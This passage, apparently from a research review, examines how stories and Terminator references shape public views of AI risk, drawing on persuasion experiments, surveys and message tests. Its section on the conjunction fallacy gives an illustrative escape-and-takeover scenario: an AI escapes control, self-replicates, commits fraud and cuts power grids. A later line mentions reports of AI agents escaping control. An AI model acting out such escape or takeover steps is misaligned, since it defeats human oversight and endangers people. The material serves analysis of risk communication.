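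For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with one chatbot remained after a month. Evidently, part of a single message's effect can last for weeks, whether or not the message is a story. The longest delay in Rahmani and colleagues' review was two years, whereas many people saw Terminator 2 as teenagers in 1991 and have heard jokes about it ever since.

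### Stories about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write about what a disaster would do to them personally, whereas a fixed story shows what it would do to somebody else. A participant first answers questions about their life. The program uses the answers to write an opening and plan a plot, then suggests the next few words whenever the participant stops typing.

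In the first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, one group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer a new treatment had cured. A third group used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but concerned a cyberattack on satellites.

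| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

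The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they clearly increased policy support only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, since science funding divides Americans more. However, they also changed their policy questions between the experiments, increasing the number from two to seven, which may account for some of the difference. The stories also tended to affect people more if they knew little about the subject.

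Opinions on AI and extinction now differ between liberals and conservatives, so the science funding result may be the better guide. A personal story about extinction is also hard to tell because the narrator would die. Neither experiment included a group that read only the facts, so the results show that a story about oneself can have more effect than a story about someone else, but they don't show whether it works better than an explanation.

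### An experiment on stories about AI

For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward led an experiment in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a harm from AI. The harms were biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the size of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

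Every story raised concern, and the versions with one victim raised it more. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a summary Ward's colleagues posted on the discussion site LessWrong, recommends vivid stories on this basis. But the difference was only 0.06 points on the rating scale. Given the large sample and the p-value of 0.016, that is at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. An advocate would gain much more by getting people to read either version than by choosing the better one.

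The team attributes the difference to vividness, but its public write-up is inconsistent. The text says that readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, while a chart caption says they found them less vivid. The published regression supports the text. The team coded the individual stories as 1 and the statistical ones as 2, and the effect through vividness was −0.04, so moving from an individual to statistics lowered concern by way of vividness. If vivid stories raise concern, as the team argues, the statistical versions must have been less vivid. The caption uses a different coding, 0 and 1, and probably has it backwards. Checking the ratings, which the team has posted online, would settle this.

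Although the direction is clear, the experiment doesn't prove that vividness was the cause. Readers worried by a story for some other reason may also rate it as more vivid. The result fits reasonably well with research on identifiable victims, in which describing one child made people feel more but not give more. Ward measured concern but not action.

The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. This is mildly encouraging for advocates who write invented scenarios, but nerve agents are frightening in any kind of story, so the comparison does not show that being invented made the story more compelling.

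None of the stories was about extinction. One LessWrong reader doubted that the result applied to extinction stories, because they have to be very specific and specific stories seemed to have backfired. The reader gave no data, but there is a well-established reason to worry about specific stories.

### How detail makes a story seem more likely

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory afterwards thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's 1978 paper also reported a second experiment, on a college football team's next season, with a similar result. He explained this by availability, the tendency to judge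 events as more likely when they come to mind easily.

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that detail can even lead people to break a basic rule of probability. They described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

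P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Judging the combination to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. Critics have argued that some students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. People make the mistake much less often when asked how many of a hundred women like Linda fit each description.

That objection does not apply to another experiment in the same paper, in which each person saw only one version. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a conference of professional forecasters. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave significantly higher estimates, even though a break in relations could also have happened in many other ways.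 The invasion made the break seem more plausible by supplying a reason for it.

A story about AI can work in the same way. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| The story so far | Chance of the new step, if the earlier ones happen | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes its developer's control | 20% | 20% |
| It copies itself onto computers around the world | 60% | 12% |
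| It makes money by fraud and hires people to help it | 50% | 6% |
| It takes control of most countries' electricity grids | 20% | 1.2% |
| It cuts off the power and most people die | 25% | 0.3% |

Each new step improves the story by answering a question a listener might have, such as how a computer program could survive, pay for anything or hurt anyone. By the end, the catastrophe may seem much more believable than it did at the start, even though the chance that everything happens exactly as described has fallen from one in five to about one in 330.

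It would be just as wrong to conclude that the risk of catastrophe is 0.3%. The bare statement "an escaped AI kills most people" covers this story and every other way it could happen. If there were thirty such stories, all mutually exclusive and each with a 0.3% chance, the total would be 9%. A listener who gives the bare statement a lower probability than the detailed story has made a mistake, but either number could be wrong. The forecasters' answers are ambiguous in the same way. Those who read about Poland may have guessed too high because of the detail, or the others may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of an obvious way for relations to collapse.

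When listeners underestimate a risk because they can't think of how it would lead to disaster, a concrete story can correct their estimate, but it can also push the estimate too high. A concrete story gives sceptics something specific to attack, and anyone who finds a flaw in one step may feel that they have refuted the whole risk. Rich Lowry's remark that people could unplug an AI that has no body is an objection to only some stories. Telling two quite different stories, as Christiano did in *What failure looks like*, makes it harder for listeners to confuse the risk with one particular plot.

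### Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that whenever he brought up advanced AI, people tended to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He objected that they were treating fictional events as if they were cases from history.

Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a screenwriter has to pick one, and picks it because it makes a good plot. Films in which humanity suddenly dies out with no warning or resistance are rare because of what audiences want to watch, so their rarity isn't evidence that such an ending is unlikely. He also thought that correcting a film's errors would not be enough, because someone who begins with *The Terminator* and adjusts it for realism will probably end up too close to it, and will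 never consider possibilities that bear no resemblance to it. Psychologists have found this kind of insufficient adjustment, called anchoring, in estimates of numbers, but Yudkowsky himself extended the idea to film plots.

Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, replied in a 2010 post titled *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*. Dai agreed that fiction provides little evidence but argued that it can provide insight by giving people ideas that are new to them. Dai's example was a 1992 science fiction novel that had introduced him to the idea that machine intelligence could go badly wrong. A reader who has met an idea in fiction can look elsewhere for reasons to accept or reject it.

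The distinction is sound, and a simple way to apply it is to remove the story and check whether the argument still works. "AI will resist being switched off, because Skynet did" fails this test. "A system cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, which is why Skynet attacks" passes, because the reason holds without the film. The second kind includes skluug's use of the film and Yudkowsky's own story about paperclips, which no one has offered as proof that such a machine exists.

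But listeners do not always separate illustration from evidence. Green and Brock's readers were about as easily persuaded by a story labelled as fiction as by one labelled as fact, and Appel and Richter's readers picked up false claims about exercise from characters in a story they knew was made up. A speaker can use *The Terminator* in a logically sound argument and still leave some of the audience with a vague belief that killer androids are coming.

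### Dystopian fiction and political violence

A story can also change opinions that its teller didn't mean to change. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) studied dystopian fiction, which depicts a bleak and usually oppressive society. In three experiments, some American adults and students read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenager becomes the symbol of a revolt against a brutal government. Others read and watched nothing. The researchers then asked participants to rate, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), how justified various actions are if people perceive a government as unjust.

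| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
| Cyberattacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

*Average ratings of 550 people across the three experiments.*

The fiction made violent and destructive action seem more acceptable, though most people still did not find it acceptable. It had no effect on opinions about peaceful disobedience. *Divergent*, a similar series that Jones and Paris included in the first experiment, raised the rating for armed rebellion by 10 points. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. The results for violent protest and armed rebellion would hold up under a stricter test, but the cyberattack result is borderline.

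The third experiment added a group that read and watched factual reports about protests in Thailand. People who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest 7 points higher than this group did, so the fiction had an effect that the factual reports did not. They also rated it 5 points higher than people who had seen nothing, but that difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with fewer than a hundred people in each group.

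Jones and Paris found no sign that dystopian fiction makes people cynical or passive, as its critics often worry. Trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, and people were no less willing to sign petitions or contact their representatives. They also believed slightly more strongly that they could take part in politics and that the government would respond. But the researchers measured these beliefs only in the third experiment, on about 200 people, so they could have missed a small decline.

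These results suggest that a gloomy story about AI need not leave people feeling helpless, at least if its characters fight back. The worry is that the clips made illegal and violent action more acceptable. *Terminator 2* also has sympathetic characters who break the law and use explosives to prevent a disaster that nobody in authority will take seriously. Jones and Paris asked about unjust governments, not AI companies, and took their measurements straight after the clips, so their results are weak grounds for predicting violence from an advocate's passing mention of Skynet. But an experiment on such references should ask people which actions they consider justified, as well as how worried they are.

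## Studies of science fiction and opinions about intelligent machines

Researchers have come closest to testing the effect of Terminator references in studies of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In April 2013 a coalition of human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to demand a ban on these weapons. Critics called the name a scare tactic, which assumes that people find "killer robots" more frightening than "autonomous weapons". Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested this assumption.

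### Experiments on the label "killer robots"

Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov in May 2013. In one question, half read about robotic weapons and half about "lethal robots". In another, half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

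The survey also asked which of several hit films and series people had seen, including *The Terminator*. Half of the respondents answered this before the questions about weapons, so they had just been thinking about films, and the rest answered it afterwards. Kevin Young and Carpenter published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* and summarised them on Good Authority, a political science website. In the sample as a whole, neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on opinion.

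People who had seen a lot of science fiction, however, were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if the survey had just reminded them of the films. Young and Carpenter describe the effect as strong, but they found it only among the keenest fans. Carpenter's earlier account of the survey, *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), reported that having seen *The Terminator* made no significant difference. Both results can be true because most people who have seen *The Terminator* are not keen science fiction fans.

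People choose how much science fiction to watch, so the fans' greater opposition could have many causes. The effect of the reminder on fans is better evidence that films matter, because respondents didn't choose whether to be reminded. Fans who see the word "Terminator" may recall dozens of stories about machines that turn on their makers, while most people recall a few images and a catchphrase. However, an effect that appears in a small subgroup but not in the full sample can easily be due to chance. Researchers should repeat the experiment before advocates rely on it.

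The survey found no overall effect, but it could have missed a small one. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between the groups is about six percentage points. The reminder was also only a list of film titles, which is milder than an advocate's comparison of AI risk to *The Terminator*. Many people in the group that didn't see the list probably thought of the Terminator anyway when they read about robots that kill.

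ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the weapons expert Paul Scharre, who wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. No survey experiment can test this, because the treatment and control groups both grew up with the films, and such an experiment can only measure the effect of one more reminder.

Respondents' own explanations give little sign that films caused their opposition to the weapons. Most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and for someone to be accountable when a machine makes a mistake. Some feared that a tyrant could use the machines, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

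People do change their opinions about these weapons when given a reason. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. The label "killer robots" therefore more likely failed because it adds no information to "autonomous weapons" than because people's opinions were fixed.

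### Terminator pictures beside a warning of extinction

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested messages closer to those advocates use. In March 2020, 1,936 American adults read a short definition of AI and were randomly assigned to four groups. One group then read about AI's benefits, one read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", one read both messages, and a control group read nothing further.

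The researchers also randomly varied the pictures. Some participants saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the murderous AI in an Avengers film. Others saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly household robots, or no pictures. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

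The texts had small effects. Average support was 2.59 among people who read about the benefits, 2.50 among those who read no text and 2.41 among those who read about the dangers. Only the difference between the benefits and the dangers was statistically clear. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but the effect of a picture depended on the text beside it. Of the sixteen combinations, support was highest (2.70) when people read about the benefits and saw the voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) when they read about the dangers and saw Skynet and Ultron.

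Among people who read the warning, the film pictures were associated with a further drop of roughly 0.26 points, or 0.28 standard deviations, which is about as large as the average effect of a fear appeal. This estimate assumes that about 28% of those people saw the film pictures, the same share as among all participants. Since people who read the warning averaged 2.41 overall, those who saw other pictures or none would have averaged about 2.48.

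This is probably an overestimate, because the lowest of sixteen averages tends to be low partly by chance. It is still the best available evidence against the idea that the film makes people laugh off a warning. If the Terminator had made extinction from AI seem ridiculous, people who saw it beside the warning should have been more relaxed about AI than those who read the warning without it, but they were apparently less relaxed.

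Bingaman and colleagues suggest that many people needed the text to know what to conclude from the pictures. If so, a film reference would work for an advocate only alongside an explanation. But they used a single sentence of text and measured support for AI immediately afterwards. They did not ask whether people believed that AI could cause extinction or how high a priority they gave that risk. The experiment also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI system.

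### Surveys of science fiction viewers

According to the University of Delaware, where Brewer works, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. If films like *The Terminator* turned people against AI, the regular viewers should have been less supportive than the others.

This does not show that science fiction makes people like AI, because someone who is fascinated by technology will probably watch more films about it and also want more of it, even if the films have no influence. Young men may be more likely to do both. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) tried to separate such differences from the effect of viewing by adjusting the 2020 survey results for age, sex, education, politics, reliance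 on technology and several other factors. After these adjustments, a person who watched science fiction nearly every day was only about 0.12 points more supportive of AI, on the scale from 0 to 4, than one who rarely watched it. The difference was not statistically significant.

Adjustment can also hide a real effect. The researchers adjusted for how closely people follow technology news, for example. If a film makes a teenager curious about robots and the teenager then starts reading technology news, the adjustment removes part of the film's influence along with the effect of self-selection.

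The team interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020 and found that science fiction viewing did not predict how their support for AI had changed since March. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, because measuring change accounts for the enthusiasm fans already had in March. But it also misses any influence films had before then. Somebody who saw *Terminator 2* in 1991 and has distrusted computers ever since would have given the same wary answer both times, and the analysis would have shown no effect.

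Viewing did predict change in combination with other habits.

| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

*Predicted support for AI in autumn 2020, from 0 to 4, for people with the same opinion in March. Estimates by Brewer and colleagues.*

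Fans who followed technology news became more favourable to AI. Most news about AI at the time was positive, so they may have concluded that the menacing films were exaggerated. Fans who often talked about technology with friends and family became much less favourable, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that frightening films come up in conversation more than reassuring ones. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. All the combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's answers. The figure of 1.77 is a prediction for people who both watch science fiction and discuss technology almost daily, and there are probably few of them.

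In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy analysed a later survey of 1,015 Americans about mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind onto a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets fit to live on. Neither technology exists. Each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing went with 0.27 points more support for mind uploading, measured on a scale from 0 to 4. Viewing was not directly linked to support for terraforming, but people who felt more absorbed in science fiction were more supportive of terraforming.

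Fiction about mind uploading is often grim. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man imprisons copied minds and makes them work as servants. Fans of such fiction may still like the idea of uploading because even a frightening story shows the technology working, or because people who already like the idea seek out the stories.

The surveys also group very different stories under "science fiction", from Skynet to Data, the kind and honest android in *Star Trek*. If Skynet makes people warier of machines and Data makes them friendlier, the two effects could cancel out in a question about the whole genre. Results also vary with the technology. Heavy viewers in Young and Carpenter's study were more opposed to autonomous weapons, while those in the Delaware surveys were at least as keen on AI as everyone else. These findings are compatible, since people can want robots without wanting them armed.

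### An experiment with a full-length robot film

Researchers can avoid self-selection by deciding who watches what. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, a retired jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is also science fiction but has no robots. It is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The researchers excluded six other students from the analysis because they already knew one of the films. The same rule would exclude nearly everyone from a similar study of *The Terminator*.

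Students who saw *Robot and Frank*, an 89-minute film about a robot that looks after an old man, said they had a much clearer idea of what humanlike robots could do for elderly people. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 two weeks later. The effect was large and barely faded, but it is unsurprising given the film's subject.

The film did not make students significantly more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points immediately and 0.12 after two weeks, so there was no sign of the delayed growth in persuasion that Appel and Richter had reported for their kidnapping story. With so few students, the immediate estimate has a margin of error of about half a point, so the film could have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

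Appel and colleagues nonetheless conclude that science fiction can lead people to accept new technology. They argue that students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that the robots suited their values, and that students who felt this way were more willing to use one. But students who already liked robots might have given high answers to all these questions. The researchers also acknowledge that understanding a technology better can put people off it, which might explain why a much clearer idea of the robots made students only slightly more willing to use one.

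*Robot and Frank* is very different from *The Terminator*, and the researchers expected that a film about a dangerous technology might have more negative results. The difference between the two measurements probably applies to both kinds of film. A film can leave people with a vivid and lasting picture of a machine while changing little about what they intend to do.

### How Hungarian students use films to imagine the future

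The scores from the surveys and experiments show little about how people use films when they think about AI. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on long interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, half of them held in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science or engineering or worked in IT. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

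The interviewers asked students to describe a very bad future involving AI and robots, a very good one, and the one they actually expected. For the bad future, many first pictured something from *The Terminator*. Others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would know what they meant. One answered just "Like the Matrix!" when asked about a distant bad future.

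Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. One student had never seen *The Terminator* and still felt influenced by it. The images evidently reach people through jokes, the internet and conversation, which is another reason surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers may find little difference.

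These numbers are very different from the American ones. When Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 people in 2020 what first came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people (just under 2%) named the Terminator or Skynet. "Robots" and "computers" were far more common answers. Much of the gap must come from the task, because asking somebody to imagine a terrible future with robots is close to asking for a film plot. People think of Skynet when asked how AI could go badly wrong, but not necessarily whenever they hear about AI.

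Students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but their descriptions tended to be brief and general, or to show a present-day home with more gadgets. They could name only a few films with a hopeful picture of technology, and more than half said that the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories, which some students also mentioned. A good future may also be harder to describe because, as one student pointed out, a world in which everyone is satisfied offers little drama.

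Most of the students thought that science fiction greatly exaggerated a real problem. Six called it entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. The students expected milder versions of what they had seen in the films, and tended to place the extreme versions 100 to 200 years away. A few thought the films were so unfairly negative that they had come to view AI more favourably.

This counts against the theory that people neglect AI risk because it is too abstract. The students could easily picture a catastrophe in concrete detail, but most did not expect one in their lifetimes. A Terminator reference would have given them a picture they already had. They lacked a reason to think that anything like it could happen soon, and a film set in the future cannot supply one.

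By 2024–25, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of ChatGPT and similar tools. Their concerns had moved towards misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some said the speed of progress made the films look less far-fetched, while others said using the tools had shown them how much the films exaggerated. Interviews with sixty students in one city cannot show how common either reaction is. They also ended in February 2025, long before the reports of AI agents escaping control and the warnings from inside the industry in 2026. Those reports and warnings may have made "100 to 200 years" a less natural answer.

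Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble a film plot, which Kelsey Piper also feared. They inferred this from how students talked about films, and did not test how anyone responded to a serious warning.

### How often people reject AI risk as science fiction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement, and why. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Lance Bush and David Moss sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed.

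| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

*One comment could fall into several categories, and some fell into none.*

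Only about ten people, under 1% of all respondents, gave science fiction as a reason. One of them thought that worried people "watch a little too many sci fi movies". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised that so few people raised it, and said that fear of seeming like science fiction had long been a major consideration in how advocates talk about AI.

The true share who find the idea too much like a film is probably higher. Someone who thinks that extinction from AI sounds silly might just write that it will not happen, and would then be counted among the 23.4% who said that AI will not cause extinction. A respondent who wrote of "catastrophic fairy tales" seems to have had a similar reaction, but was counted among those who think that people will keep control. Even if everyone in the 23.4% was reacting to films, they and the open critics of science fiction would together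 be at most 26% of those who disagreed, or about 8% of the whole sample.

The statement was about priority, and many people rejected it because they ranked other problems higher. Disbelief was not the most common objection here either. Many thought it excessive to put AI beside nuclear war, and a number said that climate change was more urgent. Among those who disagreed, 43% of respondents younger than the median age said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older respondents. Others argued that AI could not do much harm yet, and one complained that Siri could not even take down text messages reliably. Like the students in Budapest, these people could accept that AI might cause a catastrophe one day and still see no reason to act now.

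Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may invent a reason when asked. The respondents also came from an online panel and were not representative of Americans. They wrote their comments in 2023, when it was easier to say that AI was not yet dangerous.

A more important limit is that the statement did not mention any film. The survey shows that few people respond to a sober warning by calling it science fiction, but not how they would have responded if the Center for AI Safety had written that AI might do what Skynet did. The result weakens one argument on each side of the dispute. Advocates have less reason to think the public already finds the subject ridiculous, and skluug has less reason to think listeners silently make the comparison whether or not the speaker does.

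In Brewer and colleagues' survey, people whose first thought about AI was a danger, such as job loss or a takeover, were 0.26 points less supportive of AI than similar people who did not mention a danger. People whose first thought was a work of science fiction were neither more nor less supportive. Thinking of a film seems to be a poor guide to whether someone worries about AI or finds the worry amusing.

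### What happened in the killer robots campaign

Fear of ridicule can affect a campaign even if the public never ridicules it. Carpenter (2016) studied this in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* by interviewing leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attending their events. The earlier account in Good Authority describes the campaign's slow start. In 2009, a group of scientists and philosophers formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, but the established disarmament groups they asked for help turned them down. According to Carpenter, these groups worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears.

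The groups launched their campaign in 2013, six years after scientists began raising the alarm. Campaigners' limited money and many causes to choose from may have contributed to the delay. But if Carpenter is right, the association with films also delayed the campaign, before anyone had tested how the public would react. Carpenter's own survey later suggested that the public hardly reacted at all.

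However, the groups were right to expect the accusation. At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* in the debate. Only defenders of the weapons brought up science fiction, and they used it to dismiss the campaign as hype. One expert opened with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Opponents can therefore use the comparison even against a campaign that avoids it.

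Campaigners dealt with this partly by using different language for different audiences. They used the phrase "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary readers understood it and it attracted journalists. They talked about "meaningful human control" and the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians with diplomats and military lawyers. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that the first press release had explicitly ruled out the Terminator as the subject.

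Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, thought it better to bring up science fiction at the start. Otherwise, he believed, it is the "elephant in the room", and a speaker can deal with it by mentioning it briefly and moving on to real weapons. This is close to Matt Yglesias's advice for a safety researcher at a party. The campaigners' advice draws on experience of persuading governments, but it is still their impression of what worked. Carpenter is also not neutral, having called the charge of scaremongering "specious".

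Campaigners had little control over comparisons to *The Terminator*. Journalists had been writing about military robots in those terms since at least 2007, and newspaper editors added film references to the headlines of campaigners' articles, to the dismay of some of the writers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the Geneva meeting with "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" in the headline and a still from *RoboCop*.

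## Tests of messages about AI catastrophe

The campaigners against autonomous weapons relied mostly on experience to choose their words. People who warn about AI can now also draw on tests of real messages. Some of these tests measure which message people prefer, others measure what people believe after reading one, and only a few measure support for policies.

### Ranking messages against each other

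In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, so they saw each message three or four times on average. The simplest way to score a message is:

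score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

A message scores 1 if people always pick it as best, −1 if they always pick it as worst, and 0 if they pick it as best and worst equally often. The advantage over ordinary ratings is that people can't rate every message excellent.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which suggests that people do not reject every message about mass death. Weapons are a more concrete cause of death than "extinction", but they are also more familiar from the news, and the test cannot show which difference mattered.

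Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but the ranking can't establish that. Every question adds one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of the 18 messages average about zero whatever people think of them. A message's rank therefore doesn't show whether it makes people eager to act, since one would come last even if all 18 did.

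The scores also don't measure how much a message changes anyone's mind. A truck driver who already fears losing his job to AI will probably pick a message about jobs because he agrees with it, even if it tells him nothing new. A message about extinction might raise his estimate of the risk from 1% to 5% and still lose to the jobs message.

One experiment suggests that this problem is real. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Zhang randomly assigned Americans to read that AI able to threaten their jobs was either imminent or distant. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than the others, and they did not demand new policies. So even if jobs are the theme people care about most, a new message about them may change little. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' own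 focus groups also cared about jobs, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of political action.

People are also poor judges of which messages persuade them. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts showed about 500 Americans one of eleven short arguments about AI. Ten argued that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and the eleventh, included as a check, argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling, but it was among the three worst at raising their estimates of the danger. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music, but a "compelling" rating still does not mean that an argument changed someone's mind about extinction.

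The MaxDiff test is better understood as another measure of priority. Like the polls that let voters name only two issues, it makes people choose between concerns, and extinction again ranks low. The test is useful to a campaign that has room for one message on a leaflet and wants people to stop and read it. It doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail to persuade the people who read them.

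Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to rank last. But they argue in their paper for talking about everyday harms, and they present the ranking as confirmation of that strategy.

They also argue that *The Terminator* and similar films give people familiar reference points but lead them to put an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. They did not test this. The most story-like message they report was a single sentence about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, but one sentence is weak evidence about how well stories work.

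### What people believe before and after a message

Several groups have tested messages more directly by asking people how likely an AI catastrophe is, showing them a message and asking again. Average estimates have usually risen.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants to make the public more aware of existential risks, tested news articles and videos in December 2022. It surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each item (*Paper Summary*). Its *AI X-risk in the News* describes a second test in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven items.

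The audience at a book event started with much higher estimates. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, he spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave both before and after the event.

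| Test | Message | Participants | Rise in average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | A news article or video | 500 | 6.8 points (13.5% to 20.3%) |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | A news article or video | 350 | About 4 to 11 points, depending on the item |
| AI Impacts | A short written argument | About 500 | About 1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares | A one-hour event | 89 | 6.4 points (50.5% to 56.9%) |

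*Changes in percentage points. The Observatory asked about extinction in the next century. The other two asked about extinction or a severe loss of human power, and the Harvard question also assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.*

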